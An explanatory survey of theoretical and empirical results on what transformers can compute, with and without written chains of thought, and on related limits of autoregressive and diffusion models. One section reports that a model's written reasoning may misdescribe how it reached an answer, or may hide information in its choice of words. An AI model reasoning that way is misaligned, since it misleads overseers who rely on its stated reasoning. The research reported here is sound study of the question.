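A model with L + 1 layers can do this task even if its size grows only as a power of log n. So can a single-layer model that writes L intermediate steps. This was the first proof that intermediate steps help without assuming a conjecture such as TC0 ≠ P.

The exponent shrinks so fast that the bound does not apply to real prompts. For two layers of GPT-3's size, it takes effect at about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. This threshold rises steeply with each added layer, which is why Kurtulush found it far too high for a model with 7 billion weights to reach. Such thresholds show only where the proof begins to apply, and real models may well fail on much shorter prompts.

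In August 2026, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues applied the technique to quantum computing in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*. They modified the task so that very shallow quantum circuits can solve it, while text generators with a fixed number of layers still need a size that grows as a power of n. They derive this from Chen and colleagues' theorem, with a somewhat weaker bound, so the result is no more informative about prompts of realistic length.

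Arunachalam and colleagues also point out that looking up one entry in a table is in AC0, the weakest of the complexity classes in the table above. Any fixed number of lookups in a row is then in AC0 too. So the journeys that a small L-layer model gets wrong are easy to compute, and the model fails because too little information gets through its layers.

### Logical problems with any number of layers

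Peng and colleagues have a second kind of result, for transformers with any fixed number of layers. It starts from the fact that a computer can run such a transformer on N tokens with working memory proportional to log N. To compute a vector in the first layer, the program goes through the tokens one at a time and keeps only a few counters and running sums. To compute a vector in the second layer, it recomputes first-layer vectors as needed instead of storing them. This is extremely slow, but each extra layer adds only another set of counters and sums.

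The transformer's answers therefore belong to L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. If a problem lies outside L, no such transformer solves it for inputs of every length. Peng and colleagues apply this to four problems:

| Problem | Question | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Derivability | Does one statement follow from another by rules with one premise each? | L ≠ NL |
| 2-SAT | Can a list of conditions, each an OR of two variables or their negations, all be true? | L ≠ NL |
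| Horn-SAT | Can a set of facts, Horn rules and denials such as "the float does not rise" all be true? | L ≠ P |
| Circuit evaluation | What does a given circuit output for given inputs? | L ≠ P |

NL is the class of problems that a program with logarithmic memory can solve if it may also guess. To decide derivability, such a program would guess which rule to apply next and remember only the current statement. NL lies between L and P, so L ≠ P is the safer of the two assumptions, but both are unproven.

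Horn-SAT is the tank problem in another form, because the float rises exactly when the facts and rules contradict "the float does not rise". For this problem, Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 bound gives the same conclusion from the weaker assumption that TC0 ≠ P. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the memory bound was not new and offer it as a simpler route to these consequences. Both bounds concern only the worst case.

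### What the citation supports

Højer cites only the paper by Peng and colleagues as evidence that language models cannot enforce any logical structure, but its composition theorem does not support that claim. The theorem shows that once a family is large enough, a single layer of fixed size cannot express the grandparent rule or apply it with high reliability to random families. Current models have dozens of layers, and two or three are enough to express the rule for far larger families. Peng and colleagues write that these results "break down for multiple layers". The failure is also not specific to logic, since it affects looking up where Einstein was born.

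The conditional results support Højer's claim better, because adding any fixed number of layers does not avoid them. If L ≠ P, every transformer of fixed depth and log precision will get some question about Horn rules wrong when it answers in one forward pass. This does not establish his claim, because a model that cannot handle rule sets of every size can still enforce some rules. For example, suitable weights exist for modus ponens, the grandparent rule and any fixed number of rounds of forward chaining. The results also do not apply to a model that writes out as many steps as it needs, and Højer notes later in his paper that intermediate steps make a model "strictly more expressive".

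If "enforce" means "guarantee", his doubt is justified, but for a different reason. A softmax gives every token some probability, however many layers the model has, so sampling can pick a token that breaks the structure.

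## What writing out intermediate steps adds

The limits on Horn rules apply to a model that has to answer in one forward pass. A model that writes a chain of thought runs through all its layers again for every token, and each pass can use the tokens already written.

### Memory and depth

Within one forward pass, information only moves upwards from layer to layer, so a model with 32 layers can perform at most 32 layers of computation in sequence. Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the token the model picks, which becomes input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 32,000 layers of computation in sequence.

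The tokens also serve as memory, because they stay in the context and the model can attend to them at any later step. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector at a single position can hold thousands of numbers. So the chain has to write out the results that later steps need.

Li and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from reading the tokens back. They trained small transformers to combine successive rearrangements of five objects, which is another form of the cup problem. Some models wrote down the running result after each rearrangement and read it back. Others had to predict the same running results during training but never received them as input. Only the models that read their results back solved the task well. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects.

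Writing out intermediate steps also helps models without attention. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied predictors that score each possible next token with a weighted sum of the preceding text. Such a predictor cannot compute the parity of two bits in one step. But it can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, provided someone supplies suitable worked chains that show the whole computation.

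### The water tank, one fact per line

Here is a chain of thought for the five rules about the tank:

1. Water flows.
2. The tank fills.
3. The drain is shut.
4. The float rises.
5. Nothing more follows.

To write each line, the model has to find a rule whose premises are all known and whose conclusion is not. A transformer can check every rule at once if its vectors have an entry for each statement. It stores each rule's premises and conclusion at the end of that rule, and collects the known facts at the end of the text. Attention then gives each rule a score:

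score = −(number of premises not yet known) − (1 if the conclusion is already known, otherwise 0)

Both terms are dot products between a list of statements at the end of the text and a list stored with the rule, so attention can compute them. A rule with score 0 is ready to apply. If several rules are ready, a slight bias toward earlier positions determines which one is applied.

| Newly known | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Next line |
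|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump runs, valve open | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Water flows |
| Water flows | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | The tank fills |
| The tank fills | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | The drain is shut |
| The drain is shut | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | The float rises |
| The float rises | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Nothing more follows |

The chain has four derived facts, one more than the number of productive rounds, because two facts from the first round now take a line each. Every line except the last adds a statement, so a rule set with m statements never needs more than m + 1 lines. A derivation of three thousand rounds needs at least three thousand lines, but each line needs only the same few layers as a line about the tank. However, this method needs longer vectors as the number of statements grows. Models with shorter vectors can use more tokens per fact instead.

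### How much each length of chain adds

The table shows what a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can compute when some weights are chosen for the purpose.

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What it can compute | Does it cover all Horn rule sets? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Not unless TC0 = P |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 | Not unless TC0 = P |
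| Proportional to n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Unknown in general |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Yes |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute | Yes |

Li and colleagues explain why a chain of logarithmic length adds no computational power. If each token is a single bit and the chain has c log₂ n tokens, there are only nᶜ possible chains. A circuit can try all of them in parallel, check whether the model would have written every token in each one, and output the answer from the one chain that passes. This takes constant depth and polynomial size, so a model with constant precision stays within AC0.

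The result has little bearing on short chains in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a chain of ten tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible versions, so the circuit that tries them all could never be built. A real model could still gain a good deal from ten written tokens.

A chain proportional to n is enough for the cup problem, because the model can write the arrangement after each swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that transformers with polynomial-length chains can solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time. This was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class. The proof shows that a computer can simulate the model in polynomial time. If the model reads n tokens and writes t, each pass looks back over at most n + t positions, so the whole run takes roughly (n + t)²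 operations, which is polynomial if t is. The proof also shows that the transformer can imitate any program by writing one token per step.

Li and colleagues have a simpler construction, in which each token is the value of one gate in a circuit. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text and the feed-forward network computes the output, so a circuit with T gates takes T tokens. But the circuit's wiring is encoded in the position vectors, and every input length needs its own weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one model for all input lengths, although its precision has to grow.

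The table shows that a transformer with the right weights can, in principle, answer every question about every Horn rule set. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The symbol under the head and the machine's current state determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and its next state. In the simulation, each token records one such step. The model has no copy of the tape, so it has to work out from the record what the head is reading now. Suppose it has written these five steps:

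| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | right |
| 2 | 1 | b | right |
| 3 | 2 | a | left |
| 4 | 1 | c | right |
| 5 | 2 | b | left |

Kolaitis and Sengupta break the method into three operations:

1. Add up the moves to find the head. Here +1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1.
2. Find the latest earlier step at that cell. Steps 2 and 4 were both at cell 1, and step 4 is the later one.
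3. Read the symbol written then, which is c. If the head had never been there, the cell would still hold its original symbol or a blank.

The feed-forward network then looks up the current state and the symbol c in the machine's table of instructions, which gives the next token.

Attention computes averages rather than sums, which complicates the first two operations. After five steps the model has 1/5 instead of 1. At step 4, after three earlier moves, it had 1/3 for the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed length. The model stores the position h after i moves as the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i). Dividing by i changes only the vector's length, so normalisation removes the difference. The dot product of two normalised vectors is 1 if they represent the same cell and less than 1 otherwise.

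This proof assumes that attention splits its weight equally among only the best matches. It also needs a slightly modified normalisation and precise arithmetic. The dot product is about 0.95 for cells 1 and 2, but for cells 64 and 65 it is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1.

### Ordinary softmax attention

Most current language models use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) settled an open question by proving that such models can simulate every Turing machine. The proof simulates a counter machine rather than a machine with tape cells. A counter machine has a few counters and can only add to them, subtract from them and test whether they are zero, but Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

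Each token in the chain stands for one instruction. A counter's value is its starting value plus the total effect of the instructions so far, which the model can find by counting how often each one occurs. Softmax attention is good at counting. For example, the machine checks whether a text contains an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2 from their count. If there are four a's, the model writes "subtract 2" twice, the counter reaches zero and the model accepts. If there are three, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no instruction applies and the model rejects.

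Counting alone ignores the order of the letters, and Jiang and colleagues prove that a model of this kind cannot recognise palindromes without information about positions. They add a fixed pattern of position information, the same for every machine. The model pads the text with filler tokens until the binary form of the text's length encodes where each letter occurs. It also multiplies its attention scores by log n and may use hard thresholds in the feed-forward network. The theorem answers the question in principle, but an input of 40 letters needs more than two trillion filler tokens, so nobody could use the construction on an input of ordinary length.

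*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a construction in which a run of t steps takes a number of tokens proportional to t. The number of layers and the length of the vectors grow in proportion to the logarithm of the longest run the model must handle. Every intermediate value is −1, 0 or 1, and positions are written in binary. The chain records the tape head's position at regular intervals, and successive layers add the moves made since then. Further layers use binary search to find the head's latest visit to that position. An extra feed-forward step corrects small errors from softmax and rounding by moving any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number.

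Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for their construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens, which largely answers the objection that real chips have finite precision. No single model handles all inputs, but a run a thousand times longer needs only enough extra layers and vector entries for about ten more binary digits.

Context windows are finite too, so no real language model is a Turing machine. Laptops also have finite memory, and both are better judged by how much they can do within their limits. A plain chain of thought wastes space in the window because it keeps a record of every step. Brösamle and Eckstein also analyse models that stop from time to time, write a summary of the tape, the state and the head's position, and continue from the summary alone. The window then only has to be proportional to the memory the program uses, however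 long it runs.

They tested this on Sudoku, training transformers to imitate a program that tries a digit and backtracks when it leads to a contradiction. A 12-layer model with summaries was trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, but it solved 99.96% of a sample of 10,000 difficult puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens each. Sudoku suits the method because hard puzzles need no more memory than easy ones. These results leave open whether training finds such procedures without a program to imitate.

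### Rules with alternatives

Sudoku needs backtracking because its rules leave alternatives open, as does a rule with the conclusion "B or C". In 2024 Leyan Pan and colleagues constructed a transformer that decides 3-SAT in the same way. It guesses a value for a variable, derives what follows, and returns to its last guess when it reaches a contradiction. Take three short conditions:

1. A or B
2. not A, or C
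3. not A, or not C

The chain might begin with the guess that A is true. Condition 2 then requires C, but condition 3 forbids it, so the model writes that there is a contradiction and changes the guess to "not A". Now condition 1 requires B, and all three conditions hold. As with the tank, attention can check every condition in the same forward pass.

Pan and colleagues compiled their construction into a working model and tested it. The model's weights depend on the largest number of variables it has to handle, and its chains of thought can grow exponentially with that number. Unless P = NP, some growth faster than polynomial is unavoidable, because transformers with polynomial-length chains can solve exactly the problems in P. Chain of thought lets a transformer carry out the same search as an ordinary solver, but it doesn't make hard logical problems easy.

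These constructions all use weights chosen by hand or compiled from a program. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can already act as a universal computer. They wrote a universal Turing machine as 2,027 rewriting rules, each of which adds symbols to the end of a string based on the string's first few symbols. They then found a prompt that makes the model apply every rule correctly under greedy decoding. A simple outer loop feeds the model the next few symbols and appends its output to the string.

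Because the model sees only the prompt and a few symbols at a time, 2,027 checks cover every situation that can arise. They provide a rare guarantee about trained weights, but it holds only with greedy decoding and deterministic arithmetic. It does not show that the model reasons well in ordinary use. The prompt provides the instructions, the outer loop provides the memory, and the model reliably looks up entries in a table.

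### How short a chain can be

Long chains take a lot of compute, so it is useful to know how short they can be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for models in which each attention head attends only to the position that matches best.

| Problem | Minimum growth of the chain | Best known chain |
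|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N, for the whole product |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Whether a path connects two nodes, with E arrows and V nodes | E log V | E log V |

If we read each arrow as a rule with one premise, the list of rules is roughly E log V long, so in the worst case the chain of thought must be about as long as the prompt.

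The proof extends Hahn's argument about parity to models that write a chain. It first fixes some of the input bits so that every vector computed from the input depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c is the same for all input lengths. Each token in the chain then depends on only a limited number of further bits, which the proof also fixes. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, this settles the whole chain and the answer while most bits are still free, so the model gets some inputs wrong.

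Amiri and colleagues also considered chains that consist only of dots, which give the model more positions to compute at but no intermediate results. For a model with hard attention to compute parity, the number of dots has to grow faster than any polynomial in N, while a chain of running parities grows only in proportion to N.

The minimum chain lengths apply to the worst case and assume hard attention. Chiang and Cholak constructed weights that let a transformer with soft attention and log precision compute parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues argue that their bounds are still a good guide to practice, because training rarely finds such weights. When they trained transformers on parity, chains that recorded every second or third running parity worked, but sparser chains failed.

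### When the chain does the work

The steps a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. The model can compute an answer first and then write a plausible derivation, or it can omit the factor that determined the answer. If the model can produce the answer in a single pass, as in the tank example, a correct written derivation does not show that the model used it.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) proves that the content of the chain must matter for harder problems. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can achieve. Suppose someone replaces a model's chain with filler or a restatement of the question, and the model then answers in one forward pass. The original chain no longer influences the answer, and the simple replacement and the forward pass together form a constant-depth circuit, so accuracy cannot exceed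 the ceiling. This holds for every transformer of fixed depth and log precision, regardless of training.

If a model exceeds the ceiling, the extra accuracy must therefore come from the intermediate steps it wrote. The theorem holds even if those steps are unreadable or misdescribe the model's reasoning. A model could encode the information it needs in its choice of words while the sentences describe different reasoning.

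He and colleagues tested this on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements. Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, the ceiling there is one in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers that wrote a chain solved the problem at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements, but did no better than guessing when the chain was erased. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the scores of openly available reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower scores, but shuffling its tokens lowered them as much as erasing it did.

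Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on the mathematics problems in a single pass, so these losses do not prove that the problems cannot be solved that way. A model that has learned to reason in writing may be bad at answering without it. Kurtulush asked three models without built-in reasoning to answer either immediately or after writing out a chain of reasoning. The chain added 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks and at most 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge. This fits the idea that chains help with work that has to happen in sequence, though the models may also have seen some of the knowledge questions during training.

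### Loops outside the model

Developers often run a model inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model many times and keeps track of the results. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, analyse a model that can only check whether an arrow leads from one node of a graph to another, which is a lookup in AC0. The scaffold keeps a list of the nodes it has reached and queries the model about new arrows until it finds the target or runs out of nodes. If each arrow is read as a rule, the model checks whether a given rule exists, and the scaffold does the forward chaining.

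A transformer and a search scaffold can together decide whether a path exists in any graph. If TC0 does not contain all of NL, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this on its own, even with a chain of thought of logarithmic length. Training the transformer on records of the scaffold's searches does not remove this limit.

Gai and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. On competition mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion weights reached 43.6% with a scaffold that called it 85 times per problem. When they trained the same model to reproduce the whole process in one continuous text, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion weights closed the gap. In a smaller experiment on arithmetic, a longer chain of thought also closed it.

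Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that a transformer that can write polynomially many tokens can carry out the path search itself, so a long enough chain can do whatever this scaffold does. The scaffold helps in practice because an ordinary program keeps the list of nodes. A model that keeps the list in its own chain has to copy and update it correctly at every step, and a mistake in one line can cause errors in all the lines after it.

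## Why choosing the next token can be harder than checking the finished text

The limits on a single forward pass come from the transformer's fixed number of layers. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved another limit, which arises because a model that writes from left to right must choose each token before the later ones exist. This limit applies to recurrent networks and any other left-to-right design as much as to transformers.

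### A formula and its solution

Suppose every text in a collection consists of a logical formula followed by an assignment that makes it true. One text has a formula with three variables, A, B and C, and three conditions:

1. A or B
2. not A, or C
3. not A, or not B

The assignment is a string of three digits for A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A finished text is easy to check because each condition only has to be checked once, however many variables the formula has. For example, 101 satisfies all three conditions, while 110 fails condition 2.

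Writing the text is harder. Of the eight possible assignments, only 010, 011 and 101 satisfy the formula. If these three are equally common in the collection, the correct next-digit probabilities are:

- The first digit is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.
- The second digit is always 1 after 0, and always 0 after 1.
- The third digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability after 01, and always 1 after 10.

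To get the probabilities for the first digit right, a model has to count the solutions that begin with each digit. Even to tell whether the first digit can be 1, it has to determine whether any solution begins with 1. Adding a fourth condition, "not A, or not C", rules out 101, so the probability of 1 drops from 1/3 to zero. A model could try all eight assignments of three variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments, and no known method is fast for every formula.

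### The theorem

Lin and colleagues prove a formal version of this, assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a helpful string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. The string represents a model's trained weights. The assumption is unproven and somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, but most theorists believe it.

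Under this assumption, there is a distribution over texts with two properties. A simple program can score any finished text in polynomial time, in proportion to its probability. But no autoregressive model gives the correct next-token probabilities for texts of every length n if both of these grow at most polynomially with n:

- the size of the model's weights
- the computation it does for each token

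The theorem puts no limit on the data or computing power used in training, and it even allows developers to train a new, larger model for each length of text.

The proof shows that a model with the correct probabilities could be used to decide whether a given formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. A formula without a solution never appears in the collection, so the probability of its first digit is undefined. Lin and colleagues therefore add a new variable, S, in front of the others. The new formula is true when every variable is 0, or when S is 1 and the other variables satisfy the old formula. For the three conditions above, its solutions are 0000, 1010, 1011 and 1101, so the first digit is 1 with probability 3/4. If the old formula had no solution, only 0000 would remain, and that probability would be zero. The old formula therefore has a solution exactly when the probability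 that the first digit is 1 is above zero.

Rough estimates of the probabilities are just as hard, so the theorem still matters for language models even though a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the new formula has ten more variables, which must all be 0 if S is 0 but can take any values if S is 1. Every solution that begins with 1 then comes in 1,024 versions. The probability that the first digit is 0 is 1 if the old formula has no solution, and at most 1/1,025 if it has one. Estimates within a factor of 30 of the truth would be enough to distinguish these cases. Lin and colleagues prove that no model within the two limits can estimate the probabilities to within any constant factor, even if it may use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time.

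Like the TC0 results, the theorem concerns only the worst case as texts get longer. Lin and colleagues do not know whether this difficulty affects most collections of easily checked texts or only specially built ones.

Horn rules are less of a problem. Suppose each text lists some Horn rules and then a truth value for every statement. After the model has written some of the values, forward chaining can determine in polynomial time whether the rest can be filled in consistently. A model that runs this check before writing each value can always complete the text consistently. Computing exact probabilities would still be hard, because counting the solutions is hard even for Horn rules.

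### Models that escape, and what they pay

Lin and colleagues compare three kinds of model that can represent the formula-and-assignment texts. Each gives up something that an ordinary language model has.

| Kind of model | How it handles the texts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | It scores the whole finished text, with zero for a wrong assignment | Fast writing and exact probabilities |
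| Latent-variable | It first writes hidden text, such as an assignment, and then the visible text | Fast calculation of a visible text's probability |
| Lookup | It stores the correct next-token probabilities for every possible beginning | Compact size, since the table grows exponentially with the length of the text |

An energy-based model only has to check a text, which is the easy part. Turning its scores into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over all possible texts, which can be infeasible to compute. Approximate sampling methods exist, but training is also awkward. In Lin and colleagues' pilot experiments, energy-based models predicted new text worse than comparable ordinary models. They also tried a hybrid that multiplies an ordinary model's probability for a text by a learned correction for the whole text. It did slightly better than an ordinary model on all three datasets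 they tested.

A latent-variable model can generate text quickly, but the probability of that text is a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it, and there can be exponentially many.

### Searching before the first digit

A chain of thought is hidden text of this kind. The theorem limits how much a model can compute before each visible token, and intermediate tokens lift that limit. A model can guess and backtrack in its chain of thought, as Pan and colleagues' transformer for 3-SAT does, before it writes the first digit of its answer.

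The price is search time. Under Lin and colleagues' assumption, the chain still has to grow faster than any polynomial for some formulas.

The position of the hidden text matters too. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text at the end adds no power, so an explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot improve the answer. Hidden text at the beginning can remove the need for search if the model also writes the problem, because the model can choose an assignment first and then write a formula to fit. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a similar example. Completing the sentence "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" means factoring a number, which nobody knows how to do quickly for large numbers. But a program can produce such sentences quickly by picking two primes, multiplying them and then writing the sentence. A chatbot usually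 can't use this shortcut, because the user supplies the problem.

### What minimising next-token loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala's main theorem seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. It concerns tests that read the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, then output 0 or 1. For example, a test could output 1 if an assignment fails to satisfy its formula. A test's advantage is the difference between its average output on the model's continuations and on the real ones. Cao and Vempala proved that, for a suitable network size, if training finds the recurrent network of that size with the lowest next-token loss, no test of bounded size and running time has an advantage above ε. The network's size grows polynomially with k, the size of the tests and 1/ε, but does not depend on the length of the documents.

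The proof turns any successful test into a better model:

1. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often for the model's text than for real text, with advantage α.
2. Multiply the model's probability for every k-token continuation that the test flags by e^(−α), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k).
3. A slightly larger network can contain the old model and the test, and make this correction itself.
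4. So if the next larger size lowers the best possible loss by less than ε²/(4k), no permitted test has an advantage above ε.
5. The loss cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of size increases can lower it by more than that. A size chosen at random from a long enough list therefore works with a probability of at least 90%.

Nobody has to know the test or run it during training. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the threshold in step 4 is a loss difference of only 0.00000025 per token.

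A small program can check whether an assignment satisfies a formula, so Cao and Vempala's theorem covers that test. The trained network would then have to write correct assignments almost every time, which Lin and colleagues' theorem seems to rule out. The two results are compatible because Lin and colleagues allow only polynomial computation per token, while Cao and Vempala limit the network's size but let its running time grow exponentially with k. The network uses the extra time in step 2, where it goes through every possible continuation of k tokens to rescale the probabilities. For 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ continuations. Cao and Vempala write that such running times appear inevitable for some distributions, and they give factoring as an example.

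The theorem is about reliability in the sense used earlier. If every derivation in the training data is correct and a small network can check derivations, then the model's error rate on similar material is at most ε on average. The model can still fail on unusual prompts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any single output is correct. It also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which ordinary training may not do, and the proof covers recurrent networks rather than transformers.

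### Filling in blanks in any order

If committing to the first digit is the problem, a model might do better by starting elsewhere, as masked diffusion models can. During training, they learn to predict randomly blanked-out tokens from the remaining tokens on both sides. To write, they start with blanks and fill in one or more at a time, in any order.

Sudoku suits this method because some cells are much easier than others. In *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a diffusion model solved 100% of the Sudoku puzzles, while an autoregressive model solved 20.7%. On Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers, the scores were 91.5% and 45.8%. The diffusion model was also better at finding values that make a logical formula true, especially when the formula had more variables. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language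 Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), left-to-right models again failed at Sudoku and diffusion models did well. But the diffusion models were worse at fitting a straight-line relationship from examples in the prompt, which they could not reliably learn to do.

The most recent figures, from Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, show how much the order matters. They give the share of 10,000 test puzzles that each method solved completely:

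| Method | 1 cell per step | 8 cells per step | 32 cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, random order | 11.1% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Standard training, most confident cells first | 94.3% | 85.2% | 18.0% |
| PUMA, another training method, most confident cells first | 98.1% | 96.5% | 57.4% |
| PURL, which can also revise filled cells | 98.3% | 96.8% | 71.6% |

The first two rows use the same trained models, so the 83-point gap comes entirely from the order in which the model fills the cells. The ability to revise cells, which Zheng and colleagues contributed, hardly matters when the model fills one cell per step, but it helps when the model fills many at once.

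Filling several blanks at once is risky because the model picks each value independently of the others. In the three-condition formula, A is true in one of the three solutions and B in two. A model that used these probabilities to fill in both variables at once would make both true with probability 2/9 and both false with the same probability. Neither combination occurs in any solution, so the model would be wrong 4 times in 9. A Sudoku has only one solution, so a perfect predictor could fill every cell at once. The drop in the table shows how much these models still depend on the cells they have already filled.

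The high scores also depend on easy puzzles. According to *Sticky Jump Diffusions* (2026), a common Sudoku dataset contains only puzzles that a fixed set of human strategies can solve without backtracking, so it tests deduction rather than search. A model in *Noise Your Prompt* (2026), which applies diffusion to vectors instead of tokens, solved 91% of puzzles with 40 given digits but only 25% of those with 30. *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines 287 puzzles that a standard diffusion model failed and a modified one solved. In 45.6% of them, the standard model had filled in a cell while finding its value still required search. This is the same difficulty as choosing the first digit of an assignment, and being free to fill cells in any order does not always avoid it. Under the same assumption as before, a diffusion model that takes polynomially many steps, with polynomial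 computation in each, also cannot find a solution for every solvable formula.

Left-to-right models do badly at Sudoku when they have to write the grid straight away. Brösamle and Eckstein's autoregressive transformer solved nearly all the difficult puzzles it was given because it could write out guesses and backtrack before answering. Diffusion models have yet to show a general advantage in accuracy outside such puzzles. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and found that they trailed autoregressive models of similar size. One of the largest, with 100 billion weights, filled in the easier Sudoku cells first but wrote mostly from left to right on mathematics, reasoning and code.

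## Whether training finds the rules that the weights could hold

A model can avoid committing to a bad first token by working out the answer before it writes, either within a forward pass or in a chain of thought. For many rules, weights that do this exist. Training looks for them by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because gradient descent doesn't try all possible weights, it can miss a perfect solution even when the network could represent one.

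### The path-star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small puzzle on which next-token training fails. A path-star graph has a start node from which several separate paths of equal length lead outward. Here is one with two paths:

- 4 → 9 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 1 → 8 → 5

The prompt lists the arrows in random order, then names the start and a goal at the end of one path. If the goal is 5, the model should write 4, 1, 8, 5. Only the step after 4 requires a choice, and working backwards from 5 makes it easy, because the only arrow into 5 comes from 8 and the only arrow into 8 comes from 1. If each arrow is a rule with one premise, the task is to write out the derivation of 5 from 4.

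Language models normally train with teacher forcing, which means that the model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in view, rather than its own output. This makes most of the answer easy to predict:

| Node to predict | Correct nodes in view | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Trace the path back from the goal |
| 8 | 4, 1 | Find the arrow that leaves 1 |
| 5 | 4, 1, 8 | Find the arrow that leaves 8 |

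Bachmann and Nagarajan call the method in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned this shortcut, it can learn the backward trace only from predicting the first choice. This is hard because the prediction improves only when every step of the trace is right. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000, with no sign of progress until it did.

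Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a recurrent model. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about as often as picking at random would. When the researchers inserted a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, which confirms that they had learned the shortcut. More data would not help, since the shortcut also works on every additional training example.

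*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) proves that a text generator can solve the task with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the path length, so a lack of expressive power does not explain the failure.

### Attempts to fix the training

Bachmann and Nagarajan solved the problem by training models to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the start. No step then required a choice, and even small models trained from scratch succeeded. But the developer has to know in advance which direction is easy.

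They also replaced the correct earlier nodes with a dummy token, so that the model had to produce the whole path from the prompt alone. On most graphs, the models could no longer fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, the models learned the task, starting with the nodes nearest the goal.

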